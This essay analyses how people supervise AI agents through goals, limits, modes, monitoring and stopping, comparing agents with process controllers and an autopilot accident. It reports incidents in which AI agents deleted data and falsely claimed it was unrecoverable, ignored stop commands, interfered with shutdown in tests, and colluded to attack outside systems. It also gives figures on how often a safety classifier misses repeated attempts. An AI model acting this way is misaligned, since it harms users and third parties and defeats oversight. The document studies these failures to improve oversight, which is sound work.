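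Most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search are on a fixed list of tools that skip it, and edits within the project folder go through because the user can undo them with version control. The classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. In the March 2026 version, as described at its release, the classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, involve untrusted code or services, skip review or affect other people. The user can change these rules or add to them. Outside the conversation, the classifier by default treats only the agent's current project as trusted.

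Pressing one key therefore activates more than twenty rules that the user did not write. Anthropic provides a command that prints them, but a user can turn on the mode without reading any of them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. Whatever the first stage passes goes ahead. When it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material again, reasons step by step and can overrule it. This saves time and money because the expensive reasoning runs only on the small share of actions that look suspicious. Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions:

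| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 by employees) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms. In an hour with 720 harmless actions of the kind tested, the agent would be blocked about three times instead of 61. But the share of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent, so most of the misses were actions that the first stage had caught and the second stage then allowed. A team working on something fragile might prefer the stricter first stage alone, but it would be interrupted about once every twelve actions.

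When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software hands the decisions back to the user, or stops the agent if no user is present.

The two thresholds detect different things. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4 per cent of actions, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sequences of three, and a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty. Three consecutive blocks therefore usually mean that the agent keeps trying to do something forbidden, or that the classifier keeps wrongly blocking the same harmless step.

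Allowing three attempts also gives an agent that keeps pursuing a forbidden aim three chances to get past the classifier. If the classifier missed 17 per cent of such attempts, each independently of the others, the agent would get through within three tries about 43 per cent of the time. That figure is pessimistic, because a classifier that recognises the first attempt will probably recognise a similar second one, and the agent has instructions not to try again in disguise. If the judgements were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 17 per cent. The real chance would fall somewhere in this range, depending on how differently the agent words its next attempt.

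### Comparing people with the classifier

In March, Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. In August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, arguing that most people do not review that carefully. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

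The 97 per cent figure alone is little evidence of how carefully users check requests, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 per cent of them if that share were harmless. A test of whether people notice dangerous commands has to include some.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring, and approving the prompt did no damage. They blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

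| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 (about 5 per cent) of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier wrongly allowed. Having them check whatever the classifier passed would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue can explain the decline but not the low starting point, which is far below the 60 per cent or so that Yan's participants blocked when they reviewed every action. Yan's participants only had to supervise an assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers had a coding job to finish, which the prompts interrupted.

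Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers were also working outside their own projects. Developers whose own databases are at stake might read commands more closely, or might be more careless after months of harmless prompts. The study also did not measure how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The earlier figure of 0.4 per cent suggests that auto mode blocks few harmless commands, but it comes from Anthropic's own employees and an earlier version.

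Anthropic's other evidence has similar gaps. Among sessions its safety systems flagged between May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A language model also graded the harm. Apollo Research, an outside company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Across all the attacks, including some Anthropic never saw, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

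Anthropic commissioned a third test from Trajectory Labs, on instructions that attackers hide in web pages or files. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each of three recent Claude models succeeded. But in bypass mode, which lacks auto mode's protection, only 0.09 per cent of attempts on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded. The test shows that these models are hard to trick in this way, but auto mode had almost no room to improve on them.

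The case for auto mode is strongest for the quarter of sessions that would otherwise start in bypass mode, because a classifier that misses 17 per cent of overeager actions is still better than no check. The evidence is much weaker for careful reviewers, because none of these tests measured them separately. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on.

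Plan mode makes better use of the user's attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The two rates do not measure the same thing, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. But a plan arrives once, before any damage is possible, and describes the work in terms that the user can compare with what they wanted. A prompt to approve one command out of several hundred rarely allows that comparison.

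A user who approves a plan and lets the agent carry it out in auto mode makes one careful decision and also has every risky step checked. The approval covers only what the plan mentions. If the plan is to "remove unused files" and the agent later finds it needs to delete a shared folder, the user has not decided whether to allow that.

A mode's meaning can also change without the user switching modes. Between March and August, Anthropic added the category of actions that auto mode never approves, rules for handling confidential data, and a check for unsaved work before commands that could discard it. These changes made auto mode stricter, but a later one could loosen it, and the user would still see the same mode name. A mode table for an agent therefore needs a date or version number, and its owner has to reread it after an update.

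## Watching, stopping and taking over

A person who has chosen the goal, the limits and the mode still has to know when to change them, which depends on what the fast layer reports. Most supervisors need four facts:

| What the slow layer needs to know | In the tank | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | The flow is 42 litres a minute against a setpoint of 50 | Two of 30 tests still fail |
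| Closeness to saturation | The valve is 95 per cent open | The agent has spent 90 of its 100 dollars |
| Active limits | The high-level switch has cut the feed | A standing rule has just blocked a deletion |
| Current mode | Automatic, not remote setpoint | Auto mode, not manual approval |

A good inner loop keeps tracking error, the obvious signal to watch, near zero until very late. Suppose the pressure drop across the tank's feed valve falls by one per cent of its usual value every minute. The flow controller compensates by opening the valve from 60 per cent to 72 after half an hour and 85 after 50 minutes, which keeps the flow at 50 litres a minute. After 64 minutes the valve is fully open and the flow begins to fall. An alarm on a flow error of one litre a minute would sound after about 65 minutes, whereas an alarm on the valve passing 80 per cent would sound after 44, leaving 20 minutes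 to find out why the pressure is falling before the flow is affected.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on people who supervise automated plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way. The automatic system should therefore also watch for unusual movement in the process. People can't do this reliably, because even highly motivated observers lose effective attention after about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

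An AI agent can hide a fault by retrying. Suppose an agent fetches data from a supplier's website every night for a morning report, and may try up to ten times. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the report still arrives on 99.9 per cent of mornings, but the agent needs two attempts on average instead of one. If each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of failing, the report arrives on 89 per cent of mornings. A user who checks only whether the report has arrived will learn of the trouble later than one who also checks the number of attempts.

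Much of what a user knows about an agent also comes from the agent itself. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a coding agent from Replit deleted 1,206 records from an entrepreneur's database and covered the damage with about four thousand invented ones. It then falsely told the entrepreneur that nobody could recover the data. The software around the agent should therefore report test results, spending and blocked actions directly to the user. Huang also points out that a log of approved operations does not show their combined effect. Counting the records before and after the work would have shown the loss at once.

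### An autopilot at its limit

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was flying to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three, and about a minute and a half later it flamed out. The remaining engines pushed harder on the left than on the right, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right.

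The autopilot resisted by turning the control wheel to the left, which moved the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that control roll. It had no control over the rudder, the surface on the tail that a pilot would mainly use to counter uneven thrust. It could also turn the wheel only so far. The flight recorder preserved what happened:

| Time since the engine failed to respond | Wheel position | Bank |
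|---|---|---|
| 1 min 20 s | About 7° left | 2° left |
| 2 min | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 2 min 33 s | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 2 min 48 s | At the limit | Level |
| 3 min 23 s | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 3 min 40 s | About 20° left | 64° right |

For two and a half minutes, the wings stayed almost level and the heading barely changed. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign that control was being lost was the wheel's position, which the captain did not normally include in his instrument scan. His hands were off the wheel because the autopilot was flying. The autopilot's compensation also slowed the aircraft further, because holding the wings level without the rudder made it slip sideways, which added drag.

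The captain concentrated on the airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster, but by then the aircraft had banked 64 degrees. It rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. The dive tore pieces from the tail and seriously injured two people.

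The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It found that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control, and that a captain flying by hand would probably have been more alert to the growing forces. The second finding is plausible but can't be checked. The same engine had lost thrust on two other flights within the previous week, and those crews restarted it at a lower altitude without an upset. Compensating for a fault is therefore not dangerous in itself, as long as somebody deals with the fault before the autopilot reaches its limit. A warning when the wheel passed 15 degrees would have come at least half a minute before the autopilot reached that limit, and more than a minute and a half before the captain disconnected it.

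### Stopping and the cost of delay

The simplest response to a fault is to switch the fast layer off, but this is safe only if the process then comes to rest in a safe state. Closing the tank's feed valve lets the tank drain, which does no harm unless something downstream needs the liquid. An airliner at 41,000 feet has no safe resting state, so someone has to keep flying it.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. If people can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what is wrong, they can shut it down by hand. A process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

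An AI agent can usually stop safely because files don't change by themselves, but the timing can matter. Suppose an agent moves customer records between databases by deleting each one from the old database and then writing it to the new one. If it stops between the two steps, a record is lost. If it instead copies all the records, checks the copies against the originals and only then deletes the originals, it can stop at any point without losing data. A user who asks for the second order is giving the agent safe states to stop in. Anything the agent has started, such as a rented computer that costs money, may also keep running after the agent stops.

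The fast layer keeps acting until a stop takes effect. The number of actions it takes in the meantime is the user's exposure:

exposure = (detection time + decision time + stopping time) × actions per minute

Suppose a user takes 8 minutes to notice a fault, 3 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the agent. At one action every five seconds, the agent takes 144 actions in those 12 minutes. A stop button that worked instantly would prevent 12 of them, while an alarm that cut the detection time to one minute would prevent 84. If five agents had the same fault at once, they would take 720 actions in the same 12 minutes.

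The count doesn't measure how much each action can do, since one command can delete a thousand files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models as agents, sampled nearly a million actions by customers' agents. About 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 144 actions would include about one that nobody could undo. The rate is an average over very different kinds of work, so an agent that handles customer email could be far above it. A language model classified the actions, so some may be mislabelled.

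### An agent that kept deleting

Stopping an agent can also take much longer than the user expects. In February 2026, Summer Yue of Meta, the safety researcher in Yan's opening example, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. According to Huang, Yue had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't take action until I tell you to". In her real inbox, it began deleting messages without asking. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was running on and ended the process.

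Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the number in the hundreds.

Yue's explanation, as summarised in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, is that the larger inbox triggered compaction. Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's long conversation with a shorter summary to make room for the model to continue. If the summary left out the instruction to wait, the limit disappeared without Yue changing any setting. The smaller test inbox would not have revealed this, just as an autopilot's limit does not show while it has plenty of wheel travel left. Nobody appears to have confirmed the explanation independently, but it suggests that software should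 tell the user when it compacts a conversation and list the instructions that remain in force.

Yue's original limit and her stop commands were only instructions to the model. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host". Killing the processes was an enforced stop, because the operating system ended the programs regardless of how the model responded to her messages. The agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but a later summary could drop that promise just as easily as one may have dropped her original limit. A stop control should act directly on the process, and the user should be able to reach it wherever they are likely to be.

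One incident does not show how often agents ignore a stop. In shutdown tests, some language models have sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Instructing them to allow the shutdown has generally made this rarer but has not always prevented it. The set-ups were contrived, so the rates do not carry over to everyday use, but the results are another reason to keep the stop outside the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, warns against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

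### Taking over

Whoever stops a fast layer often has to do its work next. In the tank, bumpless transfer starts the new controller from the old one's output, but flight 006 had no equivalent. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, it was still holding the wheel about 20 degrees to the left. Within three or four seconds, the wheel had returned to the centre, and the force opposing the roll was gone. Ten seconds after the disconnection, the wheel was 59 degrees to the right, the direction in which the aircraft was already rolling. The NTSB concluded that the captain had become disoriented and that his actions had most probably made the situation worse.

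Boeing's training manual described how to avoid the jump. After an engine failure, the pilot should add thrust, trim the rudder until the wheel is roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot, while holding the controls firmly. By then the rudder is correcting the imbalance, so disconnecting the autopilot changes very little.

A person who takes over from an AI agent also has to start from where it left off. If the agent was halfway through changing 40 files, the person needs to know which files it has changed, which programs are still running and what is left to do. The agent's full log may contain all of this, but spread over hundreds of entries. A list of changed files and running programs, kept up to date by the software around the agent, would be quicker to read and would not depend on the agent's account of its own work.

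The person also needs to be able to do the job, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes this less likely. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may make it oscillate when taking over. Knowledge of how the process behaves also becomes harder to recall unless people use it often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong when a person takes over, so the job then takes more skill than ordinary operation.

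The captain of flight 006 had more than 15,000 flying hours. He had dealt with engine failures on 11 simulator flights in his initial 747 training, but never in the air. His airline's simulator course did not teach recovery from unusual attitudes, such as a steep bank with the nose down, and the courses of the major US airlines were similar. The autopilot handled the easy part of the flight, and he then had to take over in a situation he had not practiced.

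Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and does not measure how quickly people lose their skills. It recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so it also recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

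Programmers who delegate most of their work to an agent may face the same difficulty, though they can usually pause the agent before they take over. If the agent kept running while a user spent half an hour working out what it had been doing, it would take another 360 actions. The user should stop it first, provided the work can safely be left as it is, and look for the cause afterwards. When Claude Code falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks, the user is left with a task on which the agent is already stuck, and may not have read any of the earlier steps.

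### Whether experienced users supervise better

In its February study, Anthropic looked at how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took around 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1 per cent took more than 45 minutes.

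Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company thinks good oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. If so, users move from choosing actions to commanding through settings, as a level controller does.

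Users' reasons for interrupting fit this only partly. Claude, which also classified the interruptions, found that 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In others, users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Most of these interruptions are ordinary steering, which shows that experienced users follow the work but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

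People may step in less often as they gain experience, even though interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Users who approve each action can also intervene by refusing a permission prompt, which seems not to count as an interruption. Anthropic later reported that users refuse about 3 per cent of prompts. If a turn contains three prompts, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of refusal, the user refuses at least one in almost 9 per cent of turns. Combining these refusals with the 5 per cent interruption rate, a new user would intervene in about 13 per cent of turns, compared with the experienced user's 9 per cent. The number of prompts is an assumption, and experienced users refuse some prompts too, so this calculation shows only that a decline is possible given the published figures.

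People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay. They may have trusted the agent more from the start, or used it for work that was easier to check. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default when Anthropic collected the data, between late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people learning how to change the setting.

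The study therefore shows a different kind of supervision but doesn't show that it is better. To settle this, Anthropic would have to measure how many harmful actions each group stops and how many actions the agent takes before the user steps in. Users who stop approving each action probably save attention for more important decisions if they can undo the agent's work, but they have less control if they can't.

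Sometimes the agent stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its reasons included offering a choice between approaches (35 per cent) and getting approval before acting (11 per cent). Such questions give the user information that external monitoring could not, but they depend on the agent recognising that it should ask, and Yue's agent failed to wait even though it had been explicitly instructed to.

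Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimates that one Anthropic model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. The longest turns by Anthropic's agents were much shorter, though Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. Zhu and Cai explain why such estimates are of little use for judging supervision: the test tasks are comparatively clean, many uses need much better than 50 per cent reliability, and the hours measure how long a person would need, not how long an agent can safely run unattended.

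## Finding which setting failed after an AI incident

After an incident, somebody has to decide which setting to change, but they can't tell from the harm alone which one failed. An agent may delete a customer's records because its goal was vague, because a limit never took effect, because it ignored a limit that was in force, or because nobody read an earlier warning. A clearer goal would help only in the first case.

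### Comparing three records

An investigator needs records of the agent's actual settings (its goal, limits and mode), what the people involved believed those settings were, and what the agent did. The settings should come from the prompt and the configuration files, not from memory. Before reading the logs, people should write down what they believed, since anyone who knows the outcome may wrongly remember having had doubts. The record of the agent's actions should come from software that the agent cannot alter.

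Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a way to interpret the differences between these records. They study a person who sets an agent's purposes and boundaries in advance, lets it work, and then inspects the results and revises the settings. They identify four ways in which this can fail. Suppose an agent changes billing code that its user wanted it to leave alone:

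| Failure | What went wrong | In the example | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The settings left out or misstated something the person wanted | The user never mentioned the billing code | The person who chose the settings |
| Translation | The person stated the limit, but the system did not put it into a form that could govern the agent | The user wrote a rule that the software never loaded | The system's provider |
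| Compliance | The limit was in force and the agent acted against it | The agent read "leave the billing code alone" and changed it anyway | The system's provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compared the agent's actions with the settings | Monday's list of changed files showed the problem, but nobody read it until Friday | The person who should have read it, or the provider if the logs were unreadable |

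One incident can involve several of these failures. Inspection needs a separate check because a missed warning rarely causes the first harmful action but lets later ones happen.

Translation and compliance failures can look the same from outside. If compaction dropped Yue's instruction to wait, as she suspected, her email agent's failure was one of translation. If the instruction was still in the text the model received, the agent failed to comply. Only a copy of that text would show which happened.

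Baum and colleagues ask whether the settings were adequate to the person's role, given what that person could reasonably have anticipated. Hindsight is a poor test, because an investigator can call almost anything a specification failure when somebody could always have written a limit that would have prevented the harm. If the settings were adequate and the person inspected the work carefully, harm can still occur without any of the four failures. The person then owes an explanation but does not deserve blame. Baum and colleagues also argue that responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide up, so a user and a provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

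### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed agents to use only the intended weakness and said they would fail if they used another approach. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It ran the test without its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

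About 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Many already had the right flag but had cheated to get it, and they believed the scoring software would check their method. OpenAI's version did not check this, so those agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

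Part of the cause was a specification failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Some were impossible by the permitted method, so the agents had a target they could not reach and a reason to keep looking for other ways to pass. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task, asking about it or stopping safely.

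The intended isolation of one agent from another was never fully in place, because the agents shared an internal software service that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. That was a translation failure. The barrier to the internet did exist, but agents overcame it, so that was a compliance failure.

The agents also knowingly acted against their instructions. Their recorded reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it. Some agents refused. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

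In one case, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Unlike a flow controller on remote setpoint, these agents had no restriction on whose commands they would follow. Baum and colleagues exclude systems of interacting agents from their scheme because responsibility is harder to trace there. Here, OpenAI had built the models, run the test and read the logs, so every failure can be traced to OpenAI.

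OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to link suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, the company repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage had not understood why the messages between agents mattered. By 8 July agents were communicating again, and the attack followed on 11 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

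Stopping the run in June would probably not have been enough, since the July pause didn't prevent the attack. Before restarting the test, staff needed to know why the agents were communicating. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved that system using what it learned from the incident. Such monitoring can alert people without restricting the agents, so it need not distort a test of the models' abilities.

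OpenAI has since made this monitoring compulsory for tests and training in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The June run continued because nobody had decided that it must stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that a given alert was false.

The evidence about what the agents did also has gaps. METR found falsified records of the agents' commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though all appeared to be small tests. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. METR warns that the model, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved, was often unreliable.

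### Anthropic's evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation, affecting three organisations in total. The agents' goal was to find a flag on a fictional network. The prompt said the environment was a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Internet access was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

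The settings therefore differed from what both companies believed, so this was mainly a translation failure. The prompt passed their mistake on to the agents by telling them they had no internet access. An agent that believes this can reasonably assume that any company it finds is part of the exercise. The statement was only a false description of the environment, though it looked like a limit.

The specification also failed. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were part of the test. No one inspected the runs in time either. The earliest incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found them in July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

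Compliance is harder to judge, because nobody had told the models what to do if they reached a real system. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer internal model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

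Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as people intend. An operational failure explains why the models could reach real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

Sealing the test environment would not have prevented a related incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test whose designers had deliberately given it internet access. An investigator who knew only that a model had misused the internet might recommend the same repair for both incidents, although the second test was never meant to be isolated.

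### A government portal, a database and a keyboard

The Australian Medicare portal case is harder to classify because less is known about the settings. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service while researching public statistics. According to Mint, a news outlet, the model had trouble finding the information and then acted beyond its permissions. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Acting beyond its permissions suggests a compliance failure, but if nobody had told the model to stay on public pages, it was also a specification failure. OpenAI has since introduced stronger isolation, restricted internet access and more monitoring for similar tests. Restricting the model to approved public pages would address either failure, because the restriction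 would not depend on how the model interpreted its task.

In the Replit case of July 2025, the entrepreneur had set limits and written the key ones in capital letters, but they were still instructed limits, not enforced ones. According to Huang's account, which relies on reporting by *Fortune*, the agent worked well enough for eight days and deleted the records on the ninth. If one of the limits covered the deletion, this was a compliance failure.

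Huang also points to a specification failure. The entrepreneur approved a task, the agent chose the individual operations, and no setting described an acceptable result. Counting the records would have revealed the deletion only after it happened. Giving the agent a copy of the database and no permission to change the original would have prevented the deletion.

In September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for the technology reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Mint reports that Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when the agent asked for permission, though he had thought it would still ask him about offers. The agent did what the setting allowed, but Robb had misunderstood the setting. Pilots make a similar error when they enter the right number in the wrong mode.

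This is a specification failure, which Baum and colleagues would normally attribute to the person who chose the setting. But a person can only specify what the interface makes clear. Meta has said that it will make the permission prompt clearer, and also that Muse had not breached any privacy controls. Both can be true because an agent can stay within its permissions even when a prompt's wording leads the user to grant too much. A separate permission for accepting offers would have let Robb approve routine messages in advance and still decide on the sale himself.

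### The cases side by side

| Case | Setting people relied on | Enforced or instructed | Failure type | Change that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation from the internet and between agents; a rule on permitted methods | Isolation enforced, but incompletely; methods instructed | All four | Monitoring during the test, with no restart until staff understood the earlier warnings; a way for agents to report impossible tasks |
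| Anthropic's evaluations | No internet access | Intended as enforced; in practice only a statement in the prompt | Mainly translation; also specification and inspection | Checking the isolation before the first run; a list of systems in the test |
| Australian Medicare portal | Permission to research public statistics | Unclear; probably instructed | Probably compliance, possibly specification | Restricting access to approved public pages |
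| Replit | Limits written in capitals | Instructed | Compliance, if the limits covered deletion; also specification | Working on a copy, with no permission to change the original |
| Meta's Muse | An "Always" permission that the user thought excluded offers | A standing rule that allowed the action | Specification, with an unclear prompt | A separate permission for accepting offers |

The last column contains judgements, because nobody has rerun these incidents with the settings changed. OpenAI came closest with a test it built after the attack. Models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. The company ran this test itself, and the result covers only one kind of task.

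Five cases also can't show how often delegation fails, because nobody reports the tasks that go well. Mint reports that by May 2026 METR's database contained 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent. If those came from 10,000 tasks, the rate would be 0.44 per cent, and if they came from a million, 0.0044 per cent. Some incidents also don't become public right away. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki site, only after Reuters wrote about it.

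Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, so six runs is about one in 23,500. But these were tests of hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, and the rate depends on how many of the runs had an open path to the internet. The rate may also be too low, because a later review found a fourth incident, from January, earlier than any in Anthropic's first report.

The failure types in the table do not show which settings fail most often either. Agents that obey an instruction do not appear in incident reports, so two or three broken instructions are weak evidence of how reliable instructed limits are. Inspection that works can stop a fault before it becomes an incident, which makes inspection failures look more common than they are. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.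 To calculate a failure rate, the companies would also have to count the tasks in which the limits held.

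## Testing whether the settings give real control

Most people involved in these incidents expected their settings to work. Anthropic thought its test environment had no path to the internet, and Robb thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Three tests can expose such mistakes before they cause harm: changing a setting to see whether the agent's behavior changes, listing the worst outcomes the settings still permit, and measuring whether a correction arrives in time.

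### Change a setting and see whether the conduct changes

The idea behind this test comes from a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven on meaningful human control over autonomous systems. Baum and colleagues summarise the paper's two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires that the system would act differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people were different. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

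Tracking is easy to test in the tank. An operator who raises the level setpoint by ten centimetres should see the level rise by ten centimetres. If the controller is in manual, the level does not respond.

An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so its user has to repeat the task. Suppose the user wants to know whether the sentence "leave the billing code alone" has any effect. On a copy of the project, the agent does the same task 20 times without the sentence and 20 times with it. These are three possible results:

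| Runs that changed billing code, without the sentence | With the sentence | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | The sentence changes what the agent does |
| 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | The sentence has little or no effect |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Nothing, because the task never led the agent to the billing code |

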